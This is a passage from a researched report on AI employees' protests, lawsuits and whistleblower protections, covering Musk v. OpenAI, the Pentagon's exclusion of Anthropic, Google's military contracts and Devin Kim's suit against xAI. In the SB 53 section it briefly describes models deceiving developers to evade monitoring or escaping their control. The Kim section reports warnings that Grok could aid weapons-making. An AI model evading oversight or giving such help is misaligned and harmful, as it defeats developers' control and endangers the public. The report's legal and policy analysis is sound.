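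Courts can also hear from people who would never sign a public letter. Murati had signed neither the brief nor the Right to Warn letter. Ilya Sutskever, who praised OpenAI when he left, also testified, as did Natasha McCauley, one of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023, days before he was reinstated. In her recorded deposition, McCauley said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could believe what Altman told them. Answering a lawyer's question under oath also carries much less risk of a claim for breach of confidence than giving the same facts to a reporter.

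Musk's lawyers also had documents that former staff could not lawfully have published, including Brockman's private notes. Gonzalez Rogers quoted the notes in January when she sent the case to trial. In September 2017 Brockman wrote that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon", and asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. That November, after he and Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, he wrote that if it became a different kind of company three months later, "then it was a lie". These notes are better evidence of the founders' intentions than anything the twelve could offer, because Brockman wrote them at the time and for himself. But Brunson doubted that they proved fraud, because the nonprofit still existed. He found it hard to see how the founders had defrauded Musk unless they had explicitly promised him never to create a profit-making subsidiary.

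Musk's expert on nonprofits, David Schizer, also faced cross-examination. Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, said that no board should accept a chief executive who released a model without a safety review and misled others about whether it needed one. He was assuming facts that Musk's lawyers still had to prove. He estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 for his work. OpenAI's lawyer pointed out that the nonprofit's stake in the company was worth about $200 billion and asked what part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer replied that the nonprofit could have had more with a more careful board.

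Altman testified that Musk had wanted a controlling stake in OpenAI or a merger with Tesla, and had wanted control to pass to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Musk's lawyers spent much of their time with Altman questioning his honesty. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that they had already questioned other witnesses for days about Altman's brief removal in 2023.

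### The verdict

On May 18 the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the verdict was only advisory, but that the judge accepted it the same day. The jurors had answered questions only about the deadline, so, as Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the Daily Journal, there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust", the claim closest to the former employees' concerns. The verdict therefore does not settle whether OpenAI broke its promises.

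Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. According to The Decoder (2026), he wrote that Altman and Brockman had plainly stolen a charity and that the only question was when. The jury had just decided that question against him. Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, and Fortune (2026) reported her view that an appeal could be difficult because whether Musk had met the deadline was a question of fact. Appeals courts seldom overturn such findings. If this one did, the case would most likely return to the trial court, where Musk would still have to prove the rest of it.

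### Should former staff help a rival?

Musk owned xAI, an OpenAI competitor, and had led a $97.4 billion bid to buy OpenAI two months before the twelve filed their brief. A critic could say that they lent their reputations to a competitor by backing his suit, and that those who now worked at Anthropic were also helping their own employer. AI researchers who filed a brief in support of Anthropic in 2026 had to consider a similar objection.

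The association with Musk also made the former employees easier to dismiss. OpenAI's letter to Bonta attacked Musk at length and tended to treat other critics' interests as his, and the subpoenas sought evidence of critics' links to him. The former employees could not have continued the suit if Musk had dropped or settled it. He had already dropped one case against OpenAI in June 2024, and Brunson thought he might settle this one to protect his reputation.

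In their defence, the truth of what they said about OpenAI did not depend on whom it helped. Few people other than Musk could have brought the case, and without it Brockman's notes would probably have stayed private. Musk also sought a remedy close to theirs, since he asked for the damages to go to the nonprofit. Markov told Goldman that a large part of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood "to lose a lot of money" if Musk won. He still had an interest as an employee of a competitor, but his equity makes greed an unlikely motive.

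The defence is strongest for a witness like Campbell, who had to answer both sides' questions. It is weaker for the twelve's brief, because they chose to support one side and OpenAI could not question them. They could have limited the damage by saying in the brief what they thought of Musk's motives. Anyone who wanted the nonprofit to keep control but did not want to help Musk could sign the letter to the attorneys general. Unlike Musk, the attorneys general had no competing AI company and did not need to prove that anyone had lied to a donor.

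## Staff protests over military contracts, 2018 to 2026

When Google staff objected to a military contract in 2018, no state official could have stopped the company from working for the Pentagon. Staff could put pressure on Google only by signing letters or resigning, and the company gave up the contract. In 2026, staff objected to a much broader military contract, but Google signed it anyway.

### Project Maven and the weapons pledge

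Google supplied some of the technology for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone surveillance footage, partly to help choose targets. In the spring of 2018 thousands of Google employees signed an open letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and to promise that the company would never build technology for war. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, recounts that management at first refused. Several employees resigned in protest, the opposition grew, and Google decided not to renew the contract.

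The signatories had got Google out of the project, but Nolan reported in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026) that Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone footage work. Employees who simply did not want to contribute to drone strikes could count this as a success, but those who hoped to keep AI out of targeting could not.

Google also published AI principles that year. It promised not to build AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The principles still allowed much other military work, arguably including Maven, since software that labels objects in a video is not obviously a weapon. Separately, DeepMind, its chief executive Demis Hassabis, Jeff Dean and other senior figures pledged in 2018 to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons,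 which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Alex Turner, a research scientist who later left Google DeepMind over its military work, quotes both promises in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*.

The AI principles were only company policy, so Google could change them at any time. On February 4, 2025, Hassabis co-wrote a post announcing new principles that no longer ruled out weapons or surveillance. He then told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner pointed out the contradiction in an internal channel, where many colleagues said they were disappointed. Hassabis and Dean had made their pledge on autonomous weapons in their own names, so the announcement did not release them from it.

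### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms let them use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Rita Lin, a judge on the US District Court for the Northern District of California, later described how the two sides came into conflict in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

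In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

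Legal experts told Nolan that "any lawful use" can include what in practice amounts to mass surveillance of Americans, because agencies can lawfully buy personal data from commercial brokers and feed it to an AI system. Anthropic similarly argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. It also thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people.

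The Pentagon also had a serious argument, which was that elected leaders and their appointees, not software suppliers, answer for a war. Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that the department's other vendors would never hold a veto over it. A dispute between a company and the military over what their contract allows could also be dangerous in the middle of an operation. But this is mainly a reason to buy from someone else, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had repeatedly offered to help the department switch.

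On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. He said he would otherwise designate the company a supply-chain risk, a legal label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. The two threats conflict, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second implies that the military needs it.

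Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department what it wanted. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal papers on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

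Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government had punished the company for keeping a safety limit, and hundreds of people who worked for its competitors defended it. In contrast, when members of Congress wrote to Google about Timnit Gebru and to OpenAI about its exit agreements, they wanted the companies to treat their critics better.

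### "We Will Not Be Divided"

By February 27 staff at Google and OpenAI were circulating an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". According to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, they urged the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together" and to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

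An early count in The Decoder showed that the letter had 175 signatures from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) put the total at more than 200 on February 27. A day later there were 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI, according to Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026), and by March 10 the total was nearly 900. The organisers confirmed that each signatory was a current employee, but let people withhold their names from the public. More than 100 people who worked on AI at Google wrote separately to Dean, asking for the same limits on Gemini, the company's main AI model.

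The letter's title refers to a bargaining problem. Reece (2026) quotes a passage in which the signatories said the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". If the Pentagon needs only one of three suppliers, it has to soften its terms or go without only when all three refuse. If one accepts, the other two lose the business and the military still gets what it wanted. A chief executive who expects a rival to accept therefore has little reason to refuse. The signatories hoped to change those expectations by showing each company where people at the other stood. That was sensible, but none of them could commit their company, and executives still had to guess what other executives would do.

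### OpenAI's deal

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing. It had publicly supported Anthropic's two limits, and it said its contract protected them. Amodei called this "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. Turner writes that some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording.

Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's work on hardware and robotics since November 2024, resigned over the deal. Nolan quotes her as saying that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "are lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". Other OpenAI staff objected, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT.

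Sam Altman later apologised for what he called a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of the contract it had already signed. It is hard to tell how much the staff protest contributed to this, because paying customers were boycotting OpenAI at the same time, and the company could measure that boycott in lost subscriptions. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Nolan that the contract seemed to guarantee that the government would not use OpenAI's models for certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of the contract and that other clauses might undermine the guarantee.

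### The employees' brief and the rulings

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9. Hours later, Google and OpenAI employees acting in a personal capacity, including Dean, by then Google's chief scientist, filed an amicus brief supporting the company. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic* counted 37 signatories, and Lin later counted 38. The signatories argued that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's competitiveness and discourage experts from openly debating the risks of AI. Four days later, Google and OpenAI employees filed a brief in the second case too.

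The former OpenAI staff who supported Elon Musk in 2025 had faced the objection that they were helping a rival. That objection is weaker here because the signatories still worked for Anthropic's competitors, which stood to gain from its exclusion, and were opposing a government that their employers wanted as a customer. Google owns a stake in Anthropic, so their interests partly aligned, but it is hard to see what an ordinary engineer at either company would have gained by signing.

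The brief also did better in court than the one in Musk's case, which the judge had refused to accept. To prove that the government had retaliated against its speech, Anthropic had to show that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from speaking out. People who work on AI can give useful evidence about that, and Lin cited their brief on this point. But the government had not disputed the point, so the brief reinforced an argument that Anthropic was already winning.

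Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had excluded it under two different laws. By the end of November 2026 the courts had made four main rulings:

| Date | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Federal district court, San Francisco | Lin blocks the government-wide ban and the first designation for the time being |
| April 8 | Federal appeals court, Washington | Three judges refuse to suspend the second designation but agree to hear the case quickly |
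| August 27 | Federal district court, San Francisco | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims and permanently blocks the first designation |
| September 25 | Federal appeals court, Washington | The judges uphold the second designation by two votes to one |

In August Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. In its only justification, a four-page memo, the Pentagon complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and suggested that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Lin found no evidence that it could do so, because Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

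The majority of the appeals court in Washington, by contrast, held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of anything the company had said (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The judges noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation then under way abroad. In their view, balancing the risks was up to the President and Hegseth.

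The two courts applied different laws, so both rulings can stand for now. Lin's account of the motive fits the dates better. An official who believed Anthropic might sabotage his systems would hardly have told the company, a day after the formal designation, that a deal was close. But courts usually defer to the government on military procurement, and the appeals judges had less reason than Lin to question the Pentagon's explanation.

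On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War* (2026) reported in July that a defence bill pending in Congress would bar the Pentagon from designating an American company for declining contract terms.

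### Google's classified contract

In April, with Anthropic still excluded, news leaked that Google was close to a deal to put Gemini on the military's classified networks. More than 560 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse. They included over 20 directors, vice presidents and senior DeepMind researchers, according to ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*.

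Anthropic was willing to do classified work with two uses excluded, but these signatories wanted Google to refuse all of it. Classified networks are not connected to the public internet, so Google's staff would be unable to see how the military used the model. A limit that nobody outside the Pentagon can check may not be worth much. But the demand left Google no room to compromise, and it was a lot to ask of a company that had dropped its ban on weapons work a year earlier.

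Google signed in late April, agreeing to let the Pentagon use Gemini for "any lawful purpose". The contract states that Gemini "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, and "should not be used for" them. Experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Bullock reads the contract as also requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that interfere with lawful government uses. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, judged the agreement "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence.

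A DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan anonymously worried that if companies hand over general-purpose models on these terms now, it will be harder to tighten the terms when the models are more capable. He did not think the immediate danger was a drone running on Gemini, which is too large and slow for that.

The researcher said the letter eventually reached about a thousand signatures. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military, but the memo did not explicitly mention the new agreement. Many employees still had not heard of the agreement. Google did not respond to Nolan's questions before her article appeared on May 4.

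### Alex Turner's campaign

Turner had spent months trying to prevent the deal. By his own account, he began in January 2026, after Department of Homeland Security officers killed at least two people. He objected to Google selling cloud computing services to the parts of the department involved, and looked for an effective way to make the company stop. When the Pentagon began pressing AI companies for unrestricted use of their models, he turned his attention to that demand.

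Turner expected that Google would not take a stand on its own, so he wrote a counterproposal it could offer the Pentagon. The 25-page document set out contract language and ways to oversee the military's use of the model. Turner says experts in military and surveillance law praised it. He sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Turner writes that the senior staff never got back to him after relatively junior employees gave it a first review.

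Turner also lobbied Dean, who had joined Google when it had about 30 employees and now helped lead its work on Gemini. Dean had already spoken publicly against using AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Turner persuaded him to sign the amicus brief supporting Anthropic. Then, over lunch, he tried to persuade Dean to threaten to resign if Google gave the Pentagon unrestricted use of its AI. Turner thought Dean was too important for the company to lose.

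Outside Google, Turner approached Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for over a decade. Turner had once worked in Russell's laboratory. On stage at a conference, Russell agreed to press the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI to publish a statement supporting AI companies against government coercion, and promised to poll its members. Turner writes that neither the statement nor the poll appeared.

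A few weeks after sending his proposal, Turner learned from a Signal group that Google had signed the contract. While still an employee, he criticised it on X as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" and called it "Shameful". He does not say that Google punished him for the post. He left on June 9 without another job and published his account in Transformer, where he argued that the pledge's signatories should have explained themselves or quit.

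Few dissenters have used internal channels as thoroughly as Turner. He gave the company a draft it could have used, took it to the head of his laboratory and went public only when the decision was final. His account of how his proposal was handled is first-hand. His account of other people's choices is less certain, and Hassabis, Dean and Russell may remember these events differently. Dean stayed, and Turner inferred that he had not even threatened to leave, because a threat would probably have led to some binding limit in the contract. But Google might have refused Dean, or concluded that any binding limit would bring it the same treatment as Anthropic. By signing the brief, Dean had also taken a public risk that few executives at his level took.

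### Why the outcomes differed

Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Maven, thinks that staff have less influence than they did in 2018. Technology companies have cut costs and laid people off, and their managers hope that AI will replace some engineers. This probably makes people more reluctant to resign, and managers can more easily ignore a letter if they don't expect its signatories to leave. Yet OpenAI's staff faced the same job market in March, and OpenAI apologised and promised to renegotiate. The senior researchers who signed Google's April letter were also among the hardest people in the industry to replace. A weak labour market may have kept the protest small, but it does not explain why Google conceded less than OpenAI.

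Laura Nolan also said that after Maven, Google restricted internal communication and closed many mailing lists and its internal social network. The fall in signatures, from thousands in 2018 to about a thousand in 2026, gives this some support, as does the anonymous researcher's statement that some colleagues had never heard of the April letter. But at least 573 Google employees found and signed "We Will Not Be Divided" within days, on a website outside the company. Google's silence about the contract may have mattered more than the lack of a place to discuss it, because employees could not object in time to a deal they didn't know about.

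By the time Google signed, OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, and Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon were doing the same. Google could therefore tell its staff that refusing would change little. Refusing also changed little in 2018, because Amazon and Microsoft took over the work on drone footage. Google still withdrew then, so the presence of willing competitors does not force a company to sign.

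The threat from the government was new. In 2018 a company that turned down the Pentagon lost a contract. By April 2026 Google had seen Anthropic lose access to military customers and go to court to keep the rest of its government business. This threat explains much of Google's decision to accept "any lawful purpose". It does not explain why Google got weaker terms than OpenAI, which had negotiated with the same officials, or why Google had dropped its promise on weapons in February 2025, a year before Hegseth threatened anyone.

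Part of the explanation is probably that Google's leaders wanted the work this time. The threat to Anthropic gave them a strong reason to accept the Pentagon's terms, and the other companies' agreements gave them an answer for their critics. The work had also changed. Maven was a separate project that Google needed particular people to build, so a few refusals could seriously disrupt it. Gemini was already a general-purpose product. Much of the work that improves it for ordinary customers also improves it for the military, so an engineer who objects to military use has no obvious task to refuse. Three protests are too few to show exactly how much each cause contributed.

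### A union at Google DeepMind

Some DeepMind staff in London, seeking more power than a letter gives them, asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite. After a series of meetings with the company failed, the unions applied on November 12, 2026 to the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body that settles union recognition disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The law would require Google to respect the result. A union official complained that management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while a DeepMind spokesperson said the company had acted in good faith throughout.

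The ballot had not taken place by December 1, when *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) put the number of staff the unions would represent at 1,200. Bot Mutiny put it at about 1,000. Much of the campaign grew out of anger at the Israeli military's use of Google's technology in Gaza, though one organiser also mentioned the US government. Campaigners want the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, especially work on technology that would help armed forces automate killing.

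In November Google agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices, after Parliament gave unions a right to enter workplaces (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). But winning the ballot would not be enough to secure the right to refuse projects, because British law normally requires an employer to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays with a union recognised through this procedure. Google would have to agree to discuss military work, or the unions would have to use their bargaining power on those subjects to persuade it.

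## Devin Kim's suit against xAI and the laws that protect AI employees

Devin Kim, an engineer at xAI, says the company fired him in September 2025 because he kept warning that its chatbot, Grok, was unsafe. On June 9, 2026, he sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California state court. To win, he will have to prove his allegations and show that the law protected his warnings. American law has generally protected employees who report lawbreaking better than those who report danger.

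### Kim's allegations

Kim joined xAI in 2024 as an early member of the team that adjusts Grok's behaviour after its initial training. He later led work on its research tools, according to a post by the employment law firm Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik DeBlouw, *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports his account. Kim says Elon Musk expected xAI to test its models properly, but Jimmy Ba, a co-founder and Kim's supervisor, defied those instructions and rejected the safeguards Kim wanted. He says Ba then fired him abruptly, just before he was due to give the company's leaders a presentation on safety. Kim wants compensatory and punitive damages, and says he lost equity because of the dismissal.

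xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, and neither a formal answer nor a ruling had become public by early December 2026. The company may have had another reason for dismissing him. The date of the presentation should be easy to check, but Ba's motive will be harder to establish. Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) points out that the suit came months after a global uproar over people using Grok to digitally undress others. That gives some support to Kim's complaint about weak safeguards, but none to his claim about why he lost his job.

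Kim also had reasons to want publicity, though they don't make his account false. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had named him its president the week before, and SpaceX was about to go public.

In October, Kim repeated his allegations before the New York City Council. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had agreed to testify under oath, but the council had to subpoena Musk's company (Stan, 2026, *'These firms owe it to the public'*). The company missed one hearing and sent a witness to another on October 16. Kim told the council that only three of the company's 200 technical employees had worked on safety training in his time there (BKReader, *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*). He testified that he had warned that Grok could help people make bombs and biological weapons, and that his boss had replied that AI would "kill us all anyway" (Kang, 2026, *xAI Safety*).

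The company's witness, Gabriela Castillo Madrid, who works on government relations, said under oath that she knew nothing of Kim's dismissal or his allegations. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, told reporters she believed this was a lie. It would be surprising if Castillo Madrid didn't know, since Reuters and Bloomberg had covered the lawsuit four months earlier, but a company can send a witness who knows little. Her testimony under subpoena did not explain the dismissal. Kim's lawyers can try to question Ba in the lawsuit.

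### Why Kim has to point to a broken law

Kim accuses the companies of retaliation and wrongful discharge. California's general ban on retaliation, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects employees who tell a government agency, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate about something they reasonably believe violates a federal, state or local law. They do not have to be right, and the report can be part of their normal work. The ban also applies if an employer punishes an employee because it thinks they may be about to report something. That could help Kim, given the timing of his dismissal.

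In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that such a complaint is protected even when the manager already knows about the problem. The ruling helps employees at companies that admit their products are dangerous, but only if the danger also involves a breach of law. The law firm's post describes section 1102.5 as also protecting reports of threats to public health or safety, but the section's wording on reports to agencies and managers is narrower.

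Kim's complaint seems to have been written with this limit in mind. He argues that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", including discrimination and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Discrimination may be easier to argue, though it is the lesser danger, because a company can break some discrimination laws without meaning to, while weapons laws mostly punish people who help knowingly. A judge may also ask whether Kim was reporting a breach of law or predicting one.

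If Kim's warnings qualify for legal protection, he has to show only that they more likely than not contributed to his dismissal. xAI would then have to prove, by the much higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired him anyway for legitimate reasons.

The second claim, wrongful discharge in violation of public policy, rests on an exception that California's courts made to at-will employment. The policy must be fundamental and must already have appeared in a constitution, statute or regulation when the employer dismissed the worker. The courts set this requirement to stop judges from inventing policies. In 1998, the California Supreme Court let an inspector sue after he said he had lost his job for complaining that his employer was shipping aircraft parts that had failed inspection. The court allowed the suit because federal aviation rules required safe parts.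 Kim will find it harder to point to a similar rule that covered chatbots in September 2025. California passed one at the end of that month, but it did not take effect until the following January.

### When federal labour law protects a group letter

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 lets most private employees act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. They can write to managers, and the Supreme Court held in 1978 that they can also appeal to outsiders. Unlike the California laws Kim is using, the act does not require them to suspect a breach of law. But their requests must concern their interests as employees, such as pay, safety at work or discipline.

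Two cases show the limits of the act's protection. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes. Their union was in a dispute with the station over renewing their contract, but the leaflets didn't mention it. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, refused to protect two nursing home employees who had reported excessive heat to a state hotline, because they were complaining on behalf of the residents and not the staff.

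By this reasoning, the Google employees' petition about Timnit Gebru had a fairly good claim to protection, since it concerned a colleague's dismissal and the rules for their own research. The Right to Warn letter also concerned working conditions when it called for an end to retaliation. A letter asking Google to refuse a Pentagon contract has a weaker claim, because it is mainly about what the company sells and to whom. The signatories could argue that they would have to do the work themselves, but that argument would be more convincing from an engineer on the project than from someone in another department.

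The act excludes supervisors, so it might not have covered Gebru, who managed a team, or Kim, who held a leadership position. Employees also can't sue under it directly. They have to file a charge with the board within six months, and the board's lawyers decide whether to pursue it.

Other laws protect some group complaints. SpaceX fired eight engineers who had raised concerns about alleged sexual harassment and discrimination, and they sued. On November 10, 2026, a federal appeals court refused to send the case to arbitration (Brittain, 2026, *SpaceX must face sex-bias claims after appeals court rejects arbitration request*). According to Law360's *9th Circ. Says SpaceX Firing Fight Can Stay Out Of Arbitration*, the engineers had complained about Musk's sexually charged social media posts, and the judges ruled that they did not have to "adequately allege" harassment to avoid arbitration.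 The ruling did not decide whether SpaceX broke the law. It depends on a federal law that lets people with sexual harassment disputes stay out of arbitration, and no similar law covers an engineer who complains about biological weapons.

### What California's SB 53 protects

California's SB 53, which protects some reports of danger, became law on September 29, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and took effect on January 1, 2026. The bill's findings, in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), cite the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on the catastrophic risks that advances in AI may pose. SB 53 does part of what that report suggested. It protects employees who report dangers even when the company has broken no law, but it covers only a small group of employees and a narrow range of dangers.

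California's SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of "critical safety incidents". Under the definitions on FindLaw, one such incident is the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, if the theft leads to injury or damage. Another is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. An employee who tests models for dangerous abilities should qualify, while an engineer who prepares training data probably doesn't. Many jobs fall between the two. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the term's scope ambiguous, and Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls it "quite narrow".

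If Kim's figures are right and SB 53's definition of a covered employee included only people working on safety training, it would have covered 1.5 percent of xAI's technical staff. Security engineers and some managers would probably qualify too. Kim argued for safety but may not have been responsible for it, so the law might not have protected his warnings about danger even if it had been in force.

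The danger has to be "specific and substantial" and result from a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
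- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

Kim's warning about biological weapons fits this definition, provided Grok's answers went beyond what people could easily find elsewhere. His warnings about discrimination don't fit it, and neither do most of the risks Gebru's paper described. If a chatbot contributed to 60 deaths in 60 unrelated conversations, no single incident would reach the threshold. The definition also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, so it would not have covered Turner's objection to lawful military uses of Gemini.

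A covered employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, her manager or another covered employee with authority to deal with the problem. She needs reasonable cause for her belief, not proof. According to Sidley's *Cal SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers*, these reports are exempt from the state's public records law, an exemption that protects both the employee and the company's secrets. Because the attorney general can keep reports confidential, the case for restricting this protection to safety staff is rather weak. A company could reply that wider protection would lead to more mistaken reports and make it riskier to dismiss anyone who had filed one.

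LawAI explains that all employees whose contracts are under California law are protected when they report violations of SB 53 itself. For staff who are not covered employees, this protection comes from section 1102.5. SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a company promises in its framework to run a test before release and then skips it, any engineer who tells her manager is reporting a suspected breach of law. Breaking a pledge made only in a blog post, like OpenAI's 2023 promise of computing power for safety research, would not normally count as one.

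The rest of the section, in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), gives covered employees several advantages in a dispute. A frontier developer may not use a contract to stop them from making protected reports, so a confidentiality agreement can't keep a safety evaluator from writing to the attorney general. The burden of proof is the same as under section 1102.5. If there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, a judge can also temporarily block retaliation, which could help an employee much sooner than a trial. That order stays in force during an appeal. Almost six months after Kim filed his suit, no ruling on it had become public.

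Lawyers disagree about whether covered employees can recover damages under the law. National Law Review advises employers that they can, while Tech Policy Press criticizes the law for lacking compensatory and punitive damages. The section expressly provides for attorney's fees and court orders but doesn't mention damages. It preserves remedies under other laws, so a plaintiff who can also sue under section 1102.5 would be wise to do so.

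SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, excluding anyone a report accuses. This meets part of the Right to Warn letter's request for an anonymous route to the board. But the signatories also wanted a route to an independent organisation and anonymity that staff could verify, neither of which SB 53 requires. Quarterly updates can also come too late. If an evaluator reports a failed test on January 5 and the company releases the model on January 20, the company could wait until the end of March to tell the directors.

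### Posts, letters and leaks

Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 protects a public post, an open letter or a leak to a journalist. Both protect only employees who tell someone with authority over the problem. This restriction makes sense because an official can check an accusation before it harms anyone and can keep dangerous details secret. But if the official does nothing, the laws still don't protect an employee who goes public, however serious the danger.

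Federal labour law may protect a public letter about working conditions. California also forbids employers to control their employees' political activity, which might help someone who publicly urges the state to pass an AI law. The employer would probably argue that it had fired her for attacking its products. Neither protection was designed for warnings about catastrophe, and an employee who posts such a warning should assume the company can lawfully dismiss her.

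### New York, Illinois, Europe and Congress

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Protects reports of danger where no law is broken? | Protects going public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Yes, from covered employees, if the risk is catastrophic | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Yes, through an older labour law already in force | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed; takes effect at the start of 2027 | Yes, through an older whistleblower law already in force | No |
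| EU whistleblower directive | Covers breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026 | Generally no | Yes, under certain conditions |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed | Yes | No |

New York's RAISE Act requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A New York engineer who faces retaliation can use section 740 of the state's labour law, which covers any employee who reasonably believes that the employer's conduct breaks a law or poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". She doesn't need to work in safety, and the danger doesn't have to threaten 50 people. She normally has to try to tell her employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for emergencies and for employees who reasonably fear harm.

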